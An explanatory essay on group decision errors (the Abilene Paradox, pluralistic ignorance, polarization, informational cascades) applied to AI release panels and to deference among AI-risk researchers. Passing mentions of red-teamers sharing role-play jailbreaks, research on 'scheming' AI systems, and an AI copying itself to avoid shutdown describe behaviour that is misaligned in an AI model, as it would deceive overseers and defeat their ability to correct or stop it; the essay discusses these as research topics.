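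When the journal *Organizational Dynamics* reprinted the article in 1988, two other management scholars added commentaries. One of them, Rosabeth Moss Kanter, divided the paradox into a problem of data, because people guess wrongly what others think, and a problem of risk, because speaking is uncomfortable or dangerous. In the example, the data problem is each reviewer's estimate of a 20% chance that a colleague will object, and the risk problem is the loss of 3 from speaking first. Changing either number can end the silence. Speaking first would be worthwhile if the estimate rose to 35%, or if it stayed at 20% and the loss fell from 3 to 1.

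For the first problem, Kanter suggested presenting every proposal as a debate between alternatives and having members take turns arguing against it. She also described a large, conformist company that was setting up unattended computer terminals where employees could leave anonymous comments, which she called organisational graffiti. To reduce the risk, she recommended rewarding people who raise concerns and giving employees enough security, and enough ties outside their own team, that they do not depend on one boss. Because groups often start on a plan before anyone has a firm opinion, she also advised scheduling points at which they can still abandon it.

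Arthur Elliott Carlisle held senior managers more responsible than Harvey did. Harvey had argued that fixing the problem was not mainly the boss's job, since anyone could do it by pointing out the hidden agreement. Carlisle replied, in effect, that when people are afraid to disagree, management has already failed. He thought this fear was becoming more dangerous because subordinates increasingly had better technical training than their superiors, so a domineering or even charismatic leader could silence the people who knew most. He advised companies to hire people capable enough to find another job easily.

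Both are right about part of the problem. Any reviewer can speak first despite the risk to herself, but only her superiors can reduce that risk for everyone. Carlisle's point about expertise also applies to a company where a junior researcher may understand a test result better than the executive who wants to release the model.

### How well people read their colleagues

Harvey offered cases but no experiments, so the evidence for his mechanism comes mostly from research on pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. Miller describes a survey that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931, long before Harvey's article, in which most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities. Most nevertheless voted consistently to keep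 them out. Those in favour of admitting them were the majority but thought they were a minority.

The best-known modern example concerns drinking at American universities. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) cites a 1993 study in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. A student at a party sees people drinking but cannot tell that some of them are uneasy.

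The students' fear of standing out had some basis. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) mention research linking a moderate frequency of binge drinking with closer and more open friendships. People can therefore misjudge what their friends privately think and still be right that fitting in brings rewards.

Meetings can produce the same error even when everybody can see everybody else. Miller describes a lecturer who asks for questions and sees no hands raised. Each confused student keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid, but assumes that the others are quiet because they understand. On an interdisciplinary panel, the lawyer may not follow the machine-learning researcher's explanation of a test, and may assume from the biologist's silence that the biologist understands it. If she had read the explanation alone, she would probably have assumed that others would find it confusing too, but their silence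 in the meeting is misleading evidence that they don't.

The people who talk most can also mislead a group about what its members think. In a 1972 study at Vassar College, students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal. Studies of prisons found that guards thought other guards were less sympathetic to inmates than they were themselves. Hardline guards were more likely to present themselves as spokesmen for the rest. Two confident supporters of releasing an AI system could mislead a panel about its members' views in the same way.

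All this research depends on people reporting their own views honestly. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, point out that when a view carries a stigma, what people say about others may be closer to the truth than what they say about themselves. Some of the fraternity members may just have wanted to sound tolerant. Researchers who checked for this have often, but not always, found that it was not the main explanation for their results.

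Bursztyn and Yang reviewed 81 papers, mostly surveys and field experiments in economics and politics, that measured 434 beliefs about other people. More than half of the respondents came reasonably close to the truth on only a fifth of the beliefs they analysed. The errors also tended to run in one direction, as Harvey's theory requires. If some reviewers overestimated their colleagues' support for a release and others underestimated it, those who underestimated it would feel free to object.

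Two of their other findings fit poorly with Harvey's account. People made smaller errors about members of their own group than about outsiders, and they generally assumed that fellow members agreed with them. In an Abilene Paradox, people make large errors about close colleagues or relatives, and assume that those people disagree with them.

The conflict arises partly because researchers measure different things. Suppose three reviewers rate their own worry about a release at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and guess that their colleagues' average is 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The more worried a reviewer is, the more worried she thinks the others are, so the reviewers are projecting their own views onto the group. But all three greatly underestimate how worried the others are. Miller notes that the two patterns can therefore occur together.

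The finding that errors are smaller within a group is harder to explain away, and it suggests that a close team with a shared background should be less prone to the paradox than Harvey feared. A mixed panel may be more exposed if the lawyer sees the three technical members as outsiders. This is only an inference, because the comparison rests on eight papers, five of which are about Democrats and Republicans. Larger errors about outsiders might also affect how rival AI companies judge one another's willingness to slow down, although competition matters too.

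In all but one of the papers on correcting people's beliefs about others, beliefs moved in the intended direction, and in about 40% of the studies they moved at least halfway to the truth. Large changes in behaviour often appeared only when researchers measured it immediately after the correction. This is less discouraging for a panel about to vote than for someone trying to change a culture, because the panel needs the correction to last only until the end of the meeting.

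### Pressure from people who don't believe

Willer and colleagues showed that a reviewer who objects may meet real hostility from people who privately agree with her. If Harvey was right that group pressure is mostly imaginary, her colleagues should be relieved when she objects.

In one experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer program. All four rated A highly and B below C. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four and gave A and B the same high rating. The students then rated one another's skill as tasters, some publicly and others anonymously.

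About half of the students rated B below A, as the group had. In public, these students graded the lone dissenter lower than the tasters who had gone along with the group. In private, they graded the dissenter higher. Students who had not followed the group preferred the dissenter in both cases. Some of the apparent conformists may have been guessing, since about a fifth of all the students rated B above A, but guessing would not explain why they graded the dissenter differently when others could see their grades.

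A second experiment replaced the wine with a page of deliberate nonsense by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it between a C and a D on average. Those who rated it publicly, after seeing four others praise it, gave it about a B minus. Students who went along with the praise again graded the lone critic lower in public, but about the same as everyone else in private.

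Willer and colleagues think that people attack dissenters to prove that their own agreement is sincere. A reviewer who hides her doubts about a release may therefore criticize a colleague who voices his, which gives observers another reason to think she supports it. In a third experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign of real conviction. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan reply in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to the possibility that someone is enforcing a rule to hide their own doubts, so the criticism does not always convince them.

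In a pilot version of the wine study with 18 participants, the simulated tasters' praise for the vinegar had no measurable effect on the students' ratings. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own judgement before mild pressure can move them. A reviewer who has just watched a prompt defeat the model's safeguards is like the student tasting vinegar. But release panels face many questions on which a reviewer only suspects that the tests missed something, and that reviewer is more like the student comparing two cups of the same wine.

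Small committees may be partly protected from this kind of false agreement. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), a computer model by Damon Centola, Willer and Macy, starts with a few fanatics who support a rule that nearly everyone else opposes. Support for the rule cannot spread through the population if everyone is connected to everyone else, but it can take hold locally and spread if people see only their neighbours. This suggests that false agreement is more likely across a large company than among five people at one table. However, the silent classroom shows that people in one room can misread each other even without fanatics.

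### Silence in boardrooms and at work

The workplace study closest to the Ozyx case is James Westphal and Michael Bednar's 2005 survey of outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized American public companies. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers found that pluralistic ignorance is one reason boards persist with poor strategies. Outside directors are experienced people whose job includes challenging management, so the problem is not confined to students or nervous junior staff.

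The same article describes a group, PEERS, whose board was going along with something unlawful. When one member finally said she was uncomfortable, several others quickly agreed, as the second and third reviewers do in the example above. But the conflict that followed between her and the other members was the beginning of the end for the organisation. Speaking up in a single meeting can therefore bring both the quick solution and the real risk that Harvey describes.

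Vincent Bagire (2010) studied an actual vote at Makerere University Business School in Uganda. In 2006, its academic staff association voted to support a lawsuit against the Ministry of Education, and each member was to contribute to the legal costs. Bagire interviewed 68 employees and found that most had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought that others strongly supported it. This is almost exactly the pattern Harvey described, in a much larger group. But Bagire interviewed the staff after the vote, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from it.

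### Does hindsight create Abilene stories?

That doubt applies to most examples of the paradox, including the first one. In an epilogue to the 1988 reprint, Harvey admitted that he could not prove scientifically that the paradox occurs. His in-laws might have wanted to go to Abilene and changed their stories after a miserable trip. He was certain only that he had not wanted to go and that he had driven the car.

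After a failure, people have an obvious reason to say that they privately opposed the decision. Suppose four of five committee members sincerely support a project and one has doubts. The project fails, and three of the four supporters now say that they were never convinced. An investigator then hears four of the five members say that they privately opposed the project, and concludes that the committee was a case of the Abilene Paradox. This can happen without anyone lying, because most people have some worries about any large project, and after a failure it is easy to remember a worry as an objection.

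Zorn et al. describe an opposite effect of memory, choice-supportive bias, in which people unwittingly remember the good features of what they chose as better than they were and play down the bad ones. This can lead decision-makers to keep believing in a choice even when the evidence seems to contradict it. The bias should make people slower to disown a failed project in their own minds, but they may still disown it when talking to an investigator, especially if someone is about to be blamed.

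Harvey's Watergate example is weak because it relies on what White House aides told a Senate committee in 1973, when the scandal was public and they had every reason to sound reluctant. They said they had been uneasy about the plan to bug the Democrats' offices, but their testimony does not fit the paradox very well either. Jeb Magruder said that he and two colleagues were appalled by the first proposal, but also that they thought the information could be useful. One of the two, John Mitchell, had said at the time that the project was not acceptable, so the doubts were not entirely hidden. Herbert Porter said he had drifted along because he feared group pressure, which is consistent with pressure from colleagues who actually supported the plan.

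The Ozyx case is better evidence, because the three managers told the consultant about their doubts before they voted and before the project failed, so hindsight could not have shaped what they said. But they knew that the company was in trouble and that the president had hired the consultant to find out why, which may have encouraged them to be gloomy. Harvey also gives no record of the interviews that anyone else could check.

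Willer and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem. Nothing had failed when the students gave their ratings, and the researchers randomly chose who would answer in private, so the gap between public and private opinion was real. But a computer supplied the majority in both experiments, which means the students were responding to a consensus the researchers had invented. The experiments show that people will hide their doubts and punish someone who voices the same doubts, but not how often five real colleagues who all oppose a plan will create that consensus themselves. To find out, researchers would need to record each member's opinion before the meeting, as the consultant at Ozyx did, and do so for projects that succeed as well as those that fail.

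## The view that discussion hardens opinions and spreads early errors

In 1961 James Stoner, a management student at MIT, compared the decisions people made alone about imaginary dilemmas with those they then made in groups. In one dilemma, an engineer with a secure job could join a new company that might do very well or fail. Each participant chose the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to move, and groups then agreed on a single answer. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted, on average, alone. Psychologists called this the risky shift, and it contradicted a common assumption that committees made decisions more timid.

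The name "risky shift" was too narrow, because groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, such as whether a couple who had been quarrelling should marry. People answering those dilemmas alone had already leaned towards caution. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion also strengthened people's initial leanings on questions unrelated to risk. French secondary-school students who liked President Charles de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their negative view of Americans became more negative.

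Psychologists now call all these shifts group polarization. Pressure to agree would not produce it by itself. If five reviewers rate the case for releasing an AI model at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 and simply give way to one another, they end up near 7, their starting average, whereas a polarized group ends up at 8.

### New arguments or new company

Psychologists have two main explanations for the shift. One is that members hear more arguments for the side they already lean towards. Suppose four reviewers each know two arguments for release and one against. The argument against is the same for all four, but the arguments for release are all different. After an open discussion, each reviewer knows eight arguments for release and still only one against, and so feels much surer. This is a hidden profile in reverse, because the arguments that only one member knew support the group's first preference.

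The other explanation is that people compare themselves with their colleagues. A reviewer who rates the case for release at 7 may think she is bolder than most. When she learns that everyone else also chose 7, she moves to 8 to stay bolder than they are.

| | Persuasive arguments | Social comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What a member learns | New reasons for the side she leans towards | Where her colleagues stand |
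| Why she moves | The balance of reasons has changed | She wants to be at least as far as they are in the direction the group admires |
| What should be enough to move her | Reading their arguments without knowing their positions | Seeing their positions without hearing any arguments |

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 tests from 21 articles and found support for both the persuasive-arguments and social-comparison explanations, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.44 respectively. The two are hard to separate outside a laboratory, since a reviewer who learns that three colleagues favour delay may start thinking of reasons why they do.

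It is somewhat reassuring that arguments matter more, because people should change their minds when they hear a good new reason. But people seldom mention a fair sample of the reasons that exist. In *Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion*, Villeval reports an experiment in which people told their teammates about good feedback on their own performance more often than bad feedback. The teammates did not allow for this, so teams became more confident than they would have been after an unbiased exchange, and the weaker teams made worse bets on their own ability. A panel assessing an AI model could become overconfident in the same way if its members reported every test the model passed but only some of those it failed.

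### Two cities and 500 juries

In an experiment reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado in ten small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two sides ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

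The participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion, so they were probably not just trying to impress their neighbours. The two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so at least one presumably moved away from the better answer. The experiment was small, though, and the researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people together.

A much larger study, *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), used more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens to examine punitive damages, the money a jury makes a defendant pay as punishment. When jurors rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary polarization. When they set an amount in dollars, the jury's award was systematically higher than the median its members had favoured beforehand. Schkade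 and his colleagues attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. Discussion also made the awards more erratic, although combining several people's judgements is supposed to steady them.

Discussion on a release panel may also favor one side, but it is hard to say which. Someone can always think of another way the model might cause harm or, in a company with a launch date, another reason not to wait.

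*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites recent work suggesting that even like-minded groups can become less extreme if somebody structures the discussion well. In one Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues (2015) used moderators and discussion rules, and people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with others who shared their view. If one-sided arguments cause much of the polarization in groups, supplying the missing arguments should help. Fulay and Roy tried this with 19 students discussing how to make their campus greener, using a program that wrote comments from the perspective of absent people, such as local shopkeepers. The students said the program prompted them to discuss views they had overlooked, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether the program prevented polarization.

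The effect of discussion also depends on the mix of opinions. In experiments from the 1970s by Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein, groups that began evenly split tended to move closer together. An interdisciplinary panel therefore has some protection if its members lean in different directions, but four people from different fields who all want the launch to go ahead have much less.

### When a group should become more certain

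A shift after discussion can be exactly what the evidence calls for. Suppose four reviewers each start with even odds on whether a model is dangerous. Each then sees a test result that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so each privately puts the chance of danger at 67%. What they should conclude together depends on where the results came from:

- If all four read the same report, the odds are still 2 to 1, and the group should stay at 67%.
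- If there were two separate tests, the odds are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, and the group should move to 80%.
- If each reviewer saw a different test, with independent errors, the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and the group should move to 94%.

In the last case, the group should end up far more certain than any member was beforehand, and a panel that settled on the average of 67% would be discarding evidence. The Good Judgment Project applied this in its forecasting tournament and improved accuracy by pushing the average of its members' forecasts further from 50%.

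The juries are harder to defend in this way because their members had all seen the same case and so had few new facts to offer one another. Jurors could still have pointed out details in the evidence that others had missed, but that would not explain why the dollar awards moved mostly upwards.

To decide how far to change their own opinions, reviewers have to know what each colleague's opinion is based on. If the second reviewer is sure only because the first one was, their two opinions should count as one. Reviewers can easily count them as two when people announce their conclusions in turn without giving the evidence.

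### How two early speakers can settle the matter

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that early errors can spread even among people who reason perfectly and all want the right answer. They called this an informational cascade.

*Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a patient who is 15th in the queue for a donated kidney. Her doctors know that the teams ahead of them declined it, but not why. The earlier patients may have been too unstable for surgery or a poor match. Her doctors suspect that something is wrong with the kidney and decline it too, which makes it look even worse to the 16th team.

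Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each reviewer has privately run a test that gives the right answer two times in three. The reviewers announce their verdicts in turn without describing their tests.

1. The first reviewer says what her test showed.
2. If the second reviewer's test agrees with hers, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he is left with a tie. Assume that he then goes with his own test.
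3. If the first two agreed, the third reviewer knows of two results on one side. Even if her own test disagrees, she is more likely to be right if she follows them.
4. The fourth reviewer realises that the third would have said the same thing whatever her test showed. He learns nothing from her and faces the choice she faced, so he follows too, as does everyone after him.

If the first two reviewers disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two reviewers.

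The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3) and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is on the right side is therefore:

(4/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5

The Noisy Channel's *An Information Cascade* (2010) points out that the sequence settles on the wrong answer one time in five, and that making the group larger does not help. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that someone facing a tie tosses a coin. This raises the error rate to two in seven, or about 29%, because the second speaker's agreement is then weaker evidence.

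If the same reviewers all wrote down their own test results and somebody counted them, more reviewers would mean fewer mistakes.

| Number of reviewers | Majority is right when they speak in turn | Majority is right when somebody counts every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 7 | 79% | 83% |
| 15 | 80% | 91% |
| 25 | 80% | 96% |

A panel of five loses only two percentage points, so a cascade of this kind is a minor problem for a small committee whose members are equally well informed. The loss is much larger in a crowd, because once a cascade has begun, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1 whether three people have joined it or 3,000. If people who publish AI forecasts defer to one another, their agreement may provide little more evidence than the first few forecasts.

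Small groups have more to fear from a respected first speaker. Suppose the first reviewer's test is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right 67% of the time. The second reviewer should follow her even if his own test disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The group is then right 70% of the time, which is worse than if five reviewers who were each right 67% of the time spoke in turn, even though one member is more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, judges on the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

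Cascades depend on people giving a yes or no without their evidence. If every reviewer described her test, nobody would have to guess the reason for her verdict. Stating a probability would often be enough. Suppose the first reviewer says there is a 67% chance that the model is dangerous, and the second, whose test agrees, says 80%. A third reviewer should say 67% if her test disagrees and 89% if it agrees, so the fourth can work out her result from her number. This works only if everyone knows that each number already takes the earlier ones into account. A listener who treats 67%, 80% and 89% as three independent opinions will be far too confident.

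The theory also implies that cascades are fragile. If somebody publishes one more test that contradicts the cascade, the majority's lead falls from two to one, and the next reviewer whose own test disagrees with the majority faces a tie. She may then report her result, even if hundreds of people before her went along with the majority. A group in groupthink should be harder to persuade, because its members have come to believe in the plan and look for reasons to dismiss bad news.

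### How often people break a cascade

In laboratory tests, each participant receives a private clue, often a coloured ball drawn from a hidden urn, and the participants take turns guessing which urn it came from. Cascades form, but people break them much more often than the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that in an earlier experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, where clues were right two times in three, people whose clue contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25% of the time.

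Anderson and Holt's sequences had only six people, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 to see what happened later. With 40 people, a cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 8 of 116 sequences. The people who broke a cascade held a clue that contradicted it 84% of the time, so each break gave those who came later some information. Cascades collapsed and formed again, and when a new one favoured the other answer, the change was usually from the wrong answer to the right one.

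Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that people put too much weight on their own clue. To be right as often as possible, they should have abandoned it as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1. Weizsäcker reports that when following others was the better choice, participants earned just 53% of what they could have, which is little better than choosing at random. Critics object that his test can detect mistakes where there are none.

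In the safety-test example, when a third reviewer's result contradicts the first two, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 against hers. Many people in her position would probably stick with their own result anyway. A reviewer who did so would be wrong more often than one who followed the first two, but everyone after her would benefit from learning what she found.

These participants were strangers guessing about urns, with no reason to please anybody. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, changed the incentives. When they rewarded people for giving the same answer as others, they observed substantial cascades. When they instead paid people according to whether the majority was right, participants revealed their own clues more often. So the self-correction that Goeree and colleagues saw may be weaker in a company where a reviewer's reputation suffers if she is the only one to object,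 and stronger where the whole panel shares the credit for a correct decision.

A mathematical model by Vicky Chuqiao Yang and colleagues (2021) suggests that a group with many followers can still choose well, depending on how readily they follow. Nautilus' *What Makes Group Decisions Go Wrong. And Right* explains the model with friends choosing between two films, one of which has much better reviews. Some friends read the reviews and the others follow the group. If the followers wait for an overwhelming majority before changing their minds, the better film wins. If a slight majority is enough to sway them and there are too many of them, the result can depend on which film people happened to prefer before anyone read a review. The worse film can also win when there are few followers, if the independent thinkers who favour it refuse to reconsider.

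### Locking on when everyone shares everything

Cascades happen because evidence gets lost, but Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, found that sharing all of it does not fully solve the problem. They had 2,000 people play hiring managers in networks of ten. In each of 50 rounds, every manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates, identified only by colour, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results. Others saw an accurate record of every choice and outcome in their network.

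When one colour was the best, managers who shared results found it faster and earned 17% more. When all ten colours were equally good, sharing did not increase their earnings, but they still concentrated their hires on a few colours. In over 78% of these trials, a single colour received more than half of the hires in the final round. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the hires were spread, was 48.5% lower than among managers who worked alone.

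This happens because people stop collecting evidence about options that start badly. Suppose red candidates succeed in three of their first four jobs and blue candidates in one of four, by luck. Ten managers who share these results will all prefer red. They go on learning about red candidates, but hardly anyone hires another blue one, so blue's poor record has little chance to improve. Managers working alone see different early results, so some keep hiring blue candidates.

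Gao and Bai found the same pattern in networks of language models and in simulated managers that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Because these managers reasoned correctly, faulty reasoning cannot be the whole cause. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the paper, adds hiring professionals, with similar results.

Crowding onto red harmed the blue candidates but not the managers, because red was as good as any other colour. The experiment therefore does not show that sharing makes groups choose worse options. When there was a best option, sharing helped groups find it.

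But people who assess risk often need to find every serious problem rather than one good option. Ten testers looking for ways past a model's safeguards might share each result as it comes in. If a role-play trick works on the first morning, all ten may spend the week on variations of it, while nobody retries an attack in another language that failed twice by chance. In Gao and Bai's simulations, methods that made managers explore more, or start with higher expectations of untried groups, reduced the crowding but did not eliminate it.

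## Do people who assess AI risk reach their views independently?

Many of the people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe know one another, read the same authors and depend on the same few funders. Their agreement is a strong reason to worry if each became worried after studying the evidence alone. But if most of them adopted the views of a few early thinkers, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what those few thinkers provided. The researchers who long dismissed the danger may also have copied one another.

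### What insiders say about deference

Some complaints about deference come from inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Eight thought it was too insular, four said its members did not think enough for themselves, and three said it was too close to the leading AI companies. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". The interviewees named three people whose views others adopt too readily: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

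These counts include only people who raised a point themselves, so the other 13 did not necessarily think the field was independent-minded. McLean also looked for people with varied opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. But the interviews contain some evidence against deference. Nine of the 17 criticised the field's reliance on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Seven broadly accepted the most common story of catastrophe, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it.

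The social and financial ties are easier to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has hired people from the leading AI companies and from organisations close to its funders. The article also quotes a critique of research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, warning of groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers.

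Ties like these can produce agreement even among people who formed their views independently. Suppose 100 researchers study AI risk separately and 30 of them become worried. A funder who cares about the risk then hires those 30. A visitor to the new organisation who finds that all 30 experts are worried will greatly overestimate how convincing the evidence is, because the other 70, who did not become worried, now work on something else.

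Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers who wanted to make AI safe helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic make it more capable, while colleagues with doubts kept quiet. His main example is a method for training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Its developers presented it as a first step towards supervising stronger systems, and it helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Another OpenAI project, which led directly to ChatGPT, taught a model to browse the web, partly in the hope that being able to look things up would make it more honest.

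Ngo thinks people could defend almost any such project by saying that it would prevent a more dangerous jump in abilities later, or that somebody else would do the work anyway. That other person was often another safety-minded researcher who justified the work the same way. He blames the lack of challenge on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", which he says he shared. When he reread an old forum post on the subject, he found that he had voted strongly against it, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

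Ngo is judging former colleagues with hindsight, and some of the history is disputed. Christiano, who worked on the training method, does not think it mattered much to ChatGPT's success. But the vote was recorded at the time, and it reflects badly on the person reporting it. It also shows something closer to Janis's self-censorship than to copying. Ngo's colleagues may have come to fear AI independently and still deferred to their employers about what to do. An outsider should therefore ask separately how people formed their fears and how they decided what to do, since a field could be right about the danger but wrong about how to address it.

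### Did the sceptics copy each other?

The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed research on AI alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. People can distrust a recruiter in this way without examining any of the arguments. Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike, then a colleague at DeepMind, argued that AI with general human abilities might be about six years away, and that almost nobody else there was sympathetic except the co-founder Shane Legg.

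The academics also had better reasons, because safety researchers often published on their own forums, where outside specialists rarely checked their claims. In 2023 Krueger listed the excuses he had heard for not using the usual conferences and journals: everyone worth talking to was already a colleague, nobody knew how to write such papers, and everyone was too busy. As a result, the two groups seldom saw each other's best arguments about whether AI risk was a serious concern.

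Opinion has since moved towards concern, some of which may owe as much to convention as the earlier dismissal did. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years. Language models improved greatly over the same period, which gave people a good reason to reconsider, but the field also gained money and jobs. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that academics were taking up one fashionable branch of the field because there was free pizza, students needed advisers, and funders needed people to fund.

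### Worried researchers without company ties

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the cruder charge that AI companies invented the danger to sell products or win favourable regulation. His best evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

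Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023, and Hinton left his job at Google to do it. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the reverse of what the corporate theory predicts.

This is a good answer to the claim that people are worried because companies pay them to be, but it is much weaker evidence that they became worried independently. Alexander cites a long debate about the danger from 2013 between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Yudkowsky and other people interested in AI safety. Amodei had not yet worked in the technology industry, so he did not invent the worry to promote a company. But the debate also shows that some of the field's most influential people have been talking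 to one another for more than a decade.

The survey reaches well beyond that circle, so its results are harder to dismiss. But researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer it, and a respondent who ticks "10%" may be repeating a figure from a podcast.

### Four months of argument

If the two sides disagreed only because each lacked evidence the other had, bringing them together should have narrowed the gap between their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded them for persuading one another.

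The tournament's participants exchanged millions of words but barely changed their forecasts. According to Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), they disagreed most about AI, which the specialists considered much more dangerous than the other participants did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's published analysis, suggests that people searched for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger lies mostly in the distant future.

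The superforecasters may not have absorbed the arguments about AI because it was only one of too many topics. A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, addressed that objection by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about AI alone. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

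| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
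| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, but argument was not the only cause. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, which they could have noticed without joining the project.

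Neither study found the polarization that like-minded groups show, since the two sides did not move further apart. Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the disagreement well either, because participants in the follow-up could summarise their opponents' arguments well. Both sides agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about how to reason from there. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also trusted long chains of theoretical argument more than the sceptics did.

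Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. To illustrate how informative the better questions were for an individual, they described a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise the sceptic's estimate to only about 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.4%.

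Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their views by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising. But following peers could also start a cascade in which nine people change their estimates only because a respected colleague changed hers.

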